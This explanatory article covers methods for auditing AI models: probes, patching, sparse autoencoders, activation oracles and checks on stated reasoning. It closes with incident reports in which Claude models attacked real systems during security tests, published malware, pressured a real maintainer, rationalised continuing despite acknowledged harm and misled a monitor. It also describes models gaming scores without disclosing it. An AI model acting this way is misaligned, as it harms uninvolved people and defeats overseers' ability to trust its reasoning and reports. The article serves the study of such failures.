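The first row could describe an audit that tempts the model to lie, and the last row could describe everyday use. Catching 99% of the deceptive answers instead of 95% would barely change the last row, because nearly all the alarms come from the 999,900 honest answers. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make almost half of the alarms in that row true. To show that the rate is that low, a developer would need about 30,000 honest answers with no false alarms, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to clean test records.

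Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe is useful for choosing which answers to review. In the last row, it flags about 1% of all answers, including 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. A flag is not proof of deception, though, because more than 99% of the flagged answers are false alarms.

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUC (also written AUROC), the ranking measure that the pneumonia researchers used. A high AUC can hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates. For example, a probe could give its highest scores to 1% of honest answers and rank every deceptive answer above the other 99%. Its AUC would be 0.99, but it would catch no deception at any threshold strict enough to bring the false-alarm rate below 1%.

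### Testing for a cause

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe can read by altering the activations and observing the output. In ablation, they remove one component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. In activation patching, they replace that contribution with the value the same component had on a different input.

The bank could patch its small network using two applicants, one from the district and one from outside it, whose repayments would each take 25% of their income. It runs the network on the outsider's file, records the value of *d*, and inserts that value while the network processes the district applicant's file. Under rule B the refusal becomes an approval, and under rule A nothing changes. In a large model, researchers do the same with the activations of a whole layer or of one component, and repeat it over many pairs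 of inputs. A change in the output shows that the component affects the decision on those inputs.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *Circuits Updates*) used this kind of reasoning to explain why a model gives wrong answers to people who announce bad intentions. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

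The researchers traced the drop to the model's attention mechanism. Internal features that respond to harm interacted with a feature associated with refusal, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93% (120 of the 129 questions). This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it. They present the work as preliminary, and it covers one older model and one very simple type of question. The remaining nine errors may have another cause.

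A null result from ablation is less informative. Suppose the bank's network stored the district twice, as *d*₁ and *d*₂, and refused anyone for whom *d*₁ + *d*₂ exceeded 0.4. For an applicant from the district, the sum is 2. Deleting either copy leaves 1, so the network still refuses the applicant. An auditor who deleted one component at a time would conclude that neither copy mattered, and would have to delete both together to discover rule B.

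Interventions can also create effects that don't occur in normal operation. For example, setting *r* to zero describes an applicant with no repayments, which is not a neutral case. In a large network, an inserted value may activate a pathway that is dormant on real inputs, and the researcher may mistake it for the usual one. Defenders of one such method have replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to steer the model, but an auditor who has to explain its past decisions needs to know which pathway it used.

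### Sparse autoencoders

Patching requires researchers to decide what to patch, and a large model offers far too many candidates to try them all. Sparse autoencoders are a way of generating a shorter list. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of features, using a dictionary with more features than there are activations, but only a few features at a time. During training, it minimises

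‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

where *x̂* is the rebuilt version of the activations *x*, each *f* is the strength of one feature (zero or more), and λ sets the penalty for using features.

Suppose a loan network has two activations and the dictionary has three features. The direction for high repayments is (1, 0), for the district (0, 1), and for a recent house move (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) could be three units of high repayments plus four of the district, with a penalty of 7λ, or five units of a recent house move, with a penalty of 5λ. Both rebuild the activations exactly, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the house move, which has the lower penalty. This is the right reading if the applicant has just moved, but an applicant from the district with high repayments can produce the same activations. Real models have thousands of activations at each point, which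 makes exact coincidences rarer, but sparsity is still an assumption about how the model represents things.

The dictionary's features have no labels, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. This guess is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. The researcher can then suppress or strengthen the feature to test whether it affects the output, as Goel and colleagues did with a related type of dictionary.

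*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to identify and change features inside models, with mixed results. Developers used sparse autoencoders trained on public code to strengthen a model's features for regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and the model improved on tasks that needed them. In other cases, changing a feature affected several behaviours at once, or changed the output on some inputs but not on similar ones. A feature for refusing harmful requests, found in chat conversations, did not generalise to ordinary web text in the same model. An auditor who relied on that feature to monitor the model reading web pages could find no problems simply because the feature no longer tracked refusal.

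### Tools that turn activations into sentences

Activation oracles replace the search through features with a question in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations taken from another copy of the same model. The user runs the target model on a text, records its activations, and writes a prompt for the oracle with a question and one placeholder for each recorded list of activations. At each placeholder, the software changes the oracle's own activations *h* to

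*h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *v* is the recorded list and ‖ ‖ means length. If *h* = (3, 4), its length is 5. If *v* = (0, 2), the formula stretches it to the same length, (0, 5), and the result is (3, 9). The oracle then answers the question as it would answer any other.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers. It had to identify the instructions the target model had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words just before or after the recorded ones. For a small model, training took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

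An oracle could do well on such tasks by reconstructing the text and answering from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. If the text contains the word "pizza", an oracle that recovers the word can answer questions about pizza without revealing anything the auditor couldn't have read directly.

To test for more than this, Karvonen and colleagues trained target models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite food and sport, then gave the models only a sentence containing a person's name. The text held none of the facts, so the oracle could get them only from the activations the name produced. The oracle's accuracy was about 14% for the open-weight models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Oracles can therefore recover information that isn't in the text, but most of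 their answers in this test were wrong. The target models answered more than 80% of open questions about the same facts, so simply asking them would have been far more accurate. Oracles are more useful when the model has a reason to withhold the answer or has been trained to, as in the auditing games where Karvonen and colleagues also tested them.

The oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. It also doesn't explain how the target model uses the information. Karvonen and colleagues describe the method as "black-box interpretability", since an auditor using it to examine one neural network has to trust the output of another.

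Natural language autoencoders don't require examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One turns a list of activations *h* into a written description *z*, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

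‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR(*z*) is the rebuilt version. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 if it is perfect. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers got readable text by first training both models on summaries written by Claude, and by penalising large departures from that starting point. The descriptions still contained many false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims that Anthropic's tool made about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about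 particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details.

The same post describes an experiment showing that good reconstruction does not require truthful descriptions. The researchers trained two of these autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. One started from sensible summaries written by Claude, the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Even for the first, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage of training.

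One likely explanation is that the descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that this word contains most of the information needed for the reconstruction. An autoencoder whose training summaries described only the end of the text explained 67% of the variance. Anthropic's tool explained less, 61%, but its claims were much more accurate and plausible. Although the experiment used a small model and little data, it rules out using the reconstruction score as a measure of truth.

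Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring words, and they advise users of these tools to read for themes instead of details. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Auditors are interested in claims about what the model believes or intends, and the same rules of thumb may not apply to those.

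### Checking a description of a belief

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness with tools that turn activations into text, so the accuracy of its figures depends on whether these tools can detect a belief that nobody can observe directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by varying how much a situation resembled a test and checking whether the readings changed too. They took 50 words from each of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts, generated a description for each word, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The readings were higher for evaluations than for real use, and they fell when the researchers rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic.

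The counting rule could easily have produced false alarms. If one description in 100 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 39% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would count as aware. In a sample of 50 coding sessions from real use, only two did, so such mistakes must be much rarer than one in 100. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. The tool had detected the topic of testing rather than a belief by the model that it was being tested. That confusion would matter in any audit whose scenarios discuss safety or evaluation.

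The researchers also tested whether a description captured something the model acts on. They gave Opus 4.6 the start of a rhyming couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, which the model normally completed with a line about a starving rabbit. The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time, and some completions were odd.

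Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit might have just made the model more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When they edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit changed only words about reward and penalty, so it couldn't have promoted particular numbers directly. This is good evidence that the description had captured what the model took the incentive to be, at least in this artificial setting.

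### Many explanations for one network

Several different explanations of a network can pass the same causal test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list possible explanations exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to work out "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", and output 1 when only the first is true. Another is to work out "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*", and output 1 when either is true.

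| *a* | *b* | *a* or *b* | *a* and *b* | *a* but not *b* | *b* but not *a* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who wants to know which method the network uses can look for neurons whose activations match one of the middle columns. Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then listed the ways of assigning simple logical steps to each circuit's neurons that were consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

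They also searched in the other direction, starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for places in the network that might carry it out. They tested these places with a form of patching. They replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value for a different input, made the corresponding replacement in the network, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 perfect matches in different parts of the network.

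As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation still didn't leave just one. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions.

That last result suggests one reason the counts are so high. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit needs to produce only four correct outputs. A language model has to handle far more varied inputs, which might rule out most of the competing circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

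Any circuit that computes XOR must use both inputs, so an auditor who asked whether the network takes *b* into account would get the same answer from all 45,500 rival explanations. The explanations differ in the algorithm they describe. The bank had no reason to care about that kind of difference when its program divided instead of multiplying. Non-uniqueness is therefore a serious obstacle to claims about the exact algorithm, but a smaller one to claims about which features a network uses.

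### Three requirements for an explanation

Some explanations are too vague to be proven wrong. A saliency map that highlights the lungs in an X-ray looks convincing, but the viewer is the one who infers that the network is looking for disease. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that research on saliency maps and single neurons relied too much on this kind of intuition, which had sometimes led to illusory progress. One useful check is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it must reflect features of the image itself, such as edges, rather than anything the network learned.

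Lee and colleagues propose that evidence from inside a model should count as an evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism each time, including on data unlike the original. It is predictive if it specifies how the model will behave in untested conditions.

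Their example is a system that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that triggers the masculine form could then represent either "doctor" or "male", and sentences like those in the training data would fit both readings. If the neuron represents "doctor", the system is biased, but if it represents "male", the system may simply be using the gender it was given. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would distinguish the two. The bank had the same problem with its 200 files, but here it occurs inside the network.

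Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the requirements. Concept bottleneck models are networks built to base their decisions on concepts that experts have labelled. Attention maps show which words a model drew on.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
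| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three. The researchers rated the methods by judgement rather than by experiment. The "yes" for how well probes work on new data seems generous, since Lee and colleagues themselves warn that directions in the activations may lose their meaning far from the data that produced them. Their table leaves out patching and text readouts. Patching does well on falsifiability because it involves predicting a specific change in the output. A claim about the input in a text readout is falsifiable, but a claim about a belief can be tested only with an experiment like the one on reward and penalty.

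*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) separates claims that researchers must test with users from claims they can check by analysis alone. Testing whether someone can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs requires a user study, but the bank's auditor can check some properties by reading *w*₂.

### Explanations checked by outputs

Apart from such direct readings of the weights, most evidence in these studies depends on outputs at some point. Goel and colleagues confirmed their account of the refusal feature by counting correct answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their descriptions by counting rhymes and odd numbers, and Méloux and colleagues accepted a circuit when its answers matched the network's. *Behavioral Evidence*, a guide to validating circuits, treats matching outputs as necessary but not sufficient for a claim about a circuit. A circuit might reproduce 95% of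 a model's preference between two answers on 100 prompts but fail on prompts with different names or a different structure.

An auditor who counts internal and behavioural evidence as two separate confirmations may therefore overstate the strength of the evidence. Suppose the bank's auditor finds a circuit that compares repayments with income and gives the program's exact decisions on the 200 old files. Any circuit for rule B would do the same. If the auditor thought the test score and the circuit each favoured rule A over rule B by 4 to 1, multiplying them would give odds of 16 to 1, even though neither favours rule A.

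Interventions add information that an ordinary test can't, as when researchers remove a model's awareness of being tested. The guide to circuits recommends checking that a circuit's outputs match the model's, running tests that disable components, and checking that the circuit fails on tasks it isn't supposed to explain.

An explanation sometimes leads to a different kind of evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Written descriptions of their activations suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before the prompt contained any obvious clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. Because this evidence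 came from neither the outputs nor the activations, it tested the explanation much better than another example of the same behaviour would have.

### The turn towards near-term tools

The two best-known industrial interpretability groups have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by results (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team described a similar change over the previous year (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It had aimed to break models down into parts and explain how the parts work together. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes models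 at other levels of detail.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss it. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to this. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says the tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary defence.

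Interpretability tools are changing quickly. One recent method, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) reported a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, largely by discarding groups of activations that produce noisy readings.

Single neurons may also be more useful than researchers had thought. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. The paper also examined models trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide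 the knowledge rather than remove it. An outcome-based audit that measured only the drop in test scores could have recorded the knowledge as gone.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring, published the day before Anthropic's announcement, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. The change in priorities makes it harder to show that something is absent, because a probe or a text readout can detect only what it has learned to recognise. If such a monitor finds no sign of a hidden objective, the auditor still needs to know how often it would have missed one, and can learn that only by testing it on models whose objectives are already known.

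## What a system says about its own reasons

An auditor who can't read a system's internals, or doesn't trust the tools for reading them, can ask the system for its reasons. Suppose the bank's program sends a letter with each refusal, and all 50 letters from the test say that the applicant's repayments exceed 40% of their income. This is true of every applicant, but if the program contains rule B, none of the letters gives the actual reason for the refusal, which is that the applicant lives in the district.

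Such letters are just another output of the program, which could print the same letter under either rule. They tempt auditors because they seem to describe the decision procedure in plain words, but an auditor can instead treat a letter as a hypothesis and test it. The letter implies that the same applicant would get the loan with lower repayments, so the bank can resubmit the file with the repayments cut to 25% of income. If the program still refuses, the letter was wrong about the reason.

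A language model's stated reasoning, the text it writes before or while acting, deserves more attention than a letter written after the decision. The model's earlier text becomes part of its input, so it can affect what the model does next, and on a long problem the model may need the written steps to reach an answer. But the text may omit some influences on the action and include parts that have no effect on it.

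### Mistaken reports by people and models

People also misreport their reasons, often sincerely. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a study in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

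Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgement often can't observe what caused it, so they give a cause that seems plausible. Their explanation is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one, just as the bank's letters would be correct under rule A. So an auditor who has established that a speaker is honest still doesn't know whether the explanation is true.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a similar design to test language models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, models learned to exploit a flaw in the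 scoring in more than 99% of cases, but in five of six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

If a system's reasoning mentions a hint in only 25% of the answers the hint influenced, an auditor learns little from finding no mention of it. Suppose a hint influences 100 of 200 answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 25 of those 100 and in none of the others. The hint then influenced 75 of the 175 answers whose reasoning doesn't mention it, or 43%. Finding no mention therefore lowers the probability that the hint influenced an answer only from 50% to 43%.

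Both of those models date from early 2025, and the researchers had planted the influence themselves. In 2026, people investigating real incidents faced the harder problem of judging a model's stated reason when nobody knew in advance what had influenced it.

### Anthropic's change of mind

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional target to find hidden information. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published malware in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's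 database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said Claude "believed" that what it first encountered was part of the simulation. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to act as its developers intend. The main evidence was the model's own reasoning. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' calendars showed 2026, which was the correct year.

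In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and was no longer confident in that explanation. It said it should have avoided strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now described two faults in the models: reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the task continue, and a willingness to risk harm to complete it. This affects the remedy. Clearer information should stop a model that attacks real systems only because it has mistaken them for simulated ones, but if the model would accept the risk anyway, the information may change only what it writes.

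The researchers used four methods and stated the limits of each.

| Method | What the researchers did | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the stated reasoning | Compared the model's explanations with its actions | Models don't write down everything that affects them |
| Asking follow-up questions | Stopped the transcript at some point, inserted a question and sampled the answers | The wording affects the answers, which may also be biased |
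| Reading the activations | Used one tool that writes descriptions and another that scores single words | The first tool can invent things, and single-word scores are hard to interpret |
| Resampling edited transcripts | Changed part of a transcript, let the model continue from there and counted its actions | Edits can't fully reproduce the original test, and the model may be continuing misconduct already in the transcript |

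Language models graded most of the results, and people couldn't check every grade.

### The same evidence in and out of context

The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet by showing separate instances of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier transcript. These instances judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its original reasoning, Mythos 5 clearly treated only three results (1%) as such evidence. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

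The comparison isn't quite even, because the separate instances had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But even among the results on which the original model took a position, it called fewer than 2% real. A better defence of the model is that it had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, and the separate instances didn't see that prompt.

A reasonable reader would give that statement some weight. Suppose it made the odds 99 to 1 that everything was simulated, and each new result was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent results would then make the real internet more likely, since 2⁷ is 128. But the results weren't independent, because a good simulation would make every result look real. Similarly, according to the July statement, realistic details are common in such exercises and don't clearly show that a target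 is real. The 79% therefore shows that Mythos 5 could interpret the results differently, but not how confident the model should have been.

In follow-up questions shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in nearly 90% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the software, at around action 1,400. Later, the test software replaced much of the long transcript with a summary, as it does when a transcript outgrows the space available, and the share jumped to about 40%. The jump may therefore have come from a change in the form of the record rather than a new discovery about the internet.

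Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27% of answers) than when it was an ordinary question (13%). Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. The offer of privacy might also have encouraged the model to admit possible harm, regardless of what it had represented before. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it changed its answer to say that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 2% or less when the researchers challenged it.

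Because these answers contradict each other, they can't all be honest reports of one stable belief. The contradictions don't show which answers are honest, or whether the talk of simulation influenced the attack.

### Changing the evidence

Resampling tests that influence directly, as the bank tested its letter by changing the repayments. The researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software. In some copies of the transcript, they strengthened the signs that the internet was real, such as by adding genuine-looking certificate details. In others, they added signs of a simulation. They then let the model continue for five turns.

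When there were stronger signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed near 45%. The rate of such actions also didn't change significantly at an earlier point, before the model had done any harm. In one run, the model wrote that the site looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

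The researchers then added a line stating that the system was a live machine on the public internet and not a replica. With this line added, the model no longer took the original route to publishing the software in any run, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Together, the two results count against two simple explanations of the attack.

| Account | With stronger signs that the target is real | With an outright statement that it is real |
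|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 would stop once it seriously doubted the simulation | Fewer actions | Actions stop |
| The question of simulation had no bearing on its actions | No change | No change |
| Mythos 5 would continue unless the target was certainly real | No change | Actions stop |
| What happened | No significant change | Original route ended |

The third account fits best, and it's worrying enough for anyone deciding whether to release the model, but it doesn't settle what Mythos 5 believed. A model would produce these results if it sincerely thought a simulation 95% likely and accepted a 5% risk of harming strangers, or if it internally represented the internet as real but used any ambiguity as an excuse. The jump from 11% to 88% counts statements that the target *might* be real, which could accompany a small change in confidence. In a related experiment, the researchers asked Mythos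 5 whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might, pooled over both points in the transcript, rose only from 10% to 17%, which is within the margin of error. The outright statement may also have worked as an implicit order to stop.

The researchers didn't need to inspect the model's internals for any of this. An auditor with permission to submit edited transcripts and see the model's full reasoning can run the same test. It provides behavioural evidence about which changes in the input alter the action, and that was enough to reject the simplest version of the stated reason. To identify a belief, the auditor would also need an agreed account of what counts as a belief in a language model, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about this.

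Resampling also revealed an influence that an auditor would have little reason to suspect from the model's explanation. When the researchers added a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing in the transcript. This fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The reminder's position mattered in much the same way as the position of the stockings, and the model's recent actions seemed to make it more likely to continue.

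### When the stated reason passes the test

The same methods gave more support to the explanation from an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. It had attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. In follow-up answers, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. If its decision depended on permission, further proof that the company was real should have made little difference, and a sign withholding permission should have made a large one.

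The results followed that pattern. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited runs, and in 67% when the researchers added a registration record for a business several years old. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read information and changed nothing. A note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

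Yet the model's reasoning included a question about who owned the system, or whether the model had permission, in just 1.5% of reruns. The attack depended on an assumption about these points, so an auditor who only counted mentions of permission would have underestimated how much that assumption mattered. When the researchers asked who exactly had granted permission, and whether it covered a real company, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no permission. The question was strongly leading, so the concession shows what the model could work out when questioned rather than what it had assumed during the attack.

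The third incident involved an internal research model, which stopped on its own after recognising a real company's name. In July, Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign. But when it reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs. The researchers also tried writing the opening of the model's reasoning themselves. The model backed off in every run when they described the environment as real, in none when they described it as simulated, and in 14% when the opening was neutral. Written reasoning can therefore control what a model does, although a sentence inserted by researchers may affect the model more than one it would write itself.

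### What the internal readouts added

The activations weakly supported the suspicion that Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. A tool for reading the activations detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, gave a sign that the environment was real for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the reasoning called it simulated. The surrounding text contained nothing about being real that could explain these descriptions.

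The 19% would be more informative alongside the rate for a model working in an actual simulation. If the tool also described 15% of those environments as real, little of the 19% would remain to be explained. The same tool found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers, or 4%, with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its targets were simulated, so the description may only summarise the text. It considers the internal evidence inconclusive on its own.

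Of the four methods, the researchers still trusted stated reasoning and follow-up answers most, because people have the most experience interpreting them. But that experience doesn't make the text a more accurate account of its causes, and the July mistake came from this kind of evidence. According to the assessment, model-graded results are most reliable when they compare conditions, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both. Resampling is therefore better evidence of whether a stated reason influenced an action, though researchers still need the stated reasoning to work out what to change.

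### A persuaded monitor and an audit that gave no warning

Mythos 5's explanation also misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the event. When Anthropic showed it the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the talk of simulation led it to treat them as permitted by the exercise. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the commands and results, it flagged about 50%.

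Hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor doesn't always help. In the internal research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and having someone review cases where the two results differ widely, would keep the useful admissions and expose some of the misleading excuses. This would also produce more alarms to review.

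Audits before release had found no sign of misconduct this severe. In its pre-release assessment, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. After the incidents, the company built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. The earlier audits had never combined mixed signals about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The new rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because another model was trying to provoke misconduct, but they show a large difference between two models that the earlier assessment had rated as similar.

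### The UK replications

The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was separate from these. UK AISI reported in August that models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted harmful code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

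The institute was at first more careful than Anthropic had been. It said it was not yet sure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October the institute published experiments on the question, all run in simulated copies of the incident without internet access.

Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that carried the model's earlier work forward. The original had misleadingly called real people "personas", so they first replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person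 and whether the attack was in scope.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. If the true rate were below 89%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing this in all 25. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. They note that such an order would normally come from the developer or user rather than from a summary, which may have given it less authority.

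Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but was slight or absent in the others.

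The gap between answer and action has at least two possible explanations. The model may have represented the harm during the task without this changing what it did, or it may have assessed the harm only when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training for good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Either way, an auditor can't substitute a good answer for observing the model during the task.

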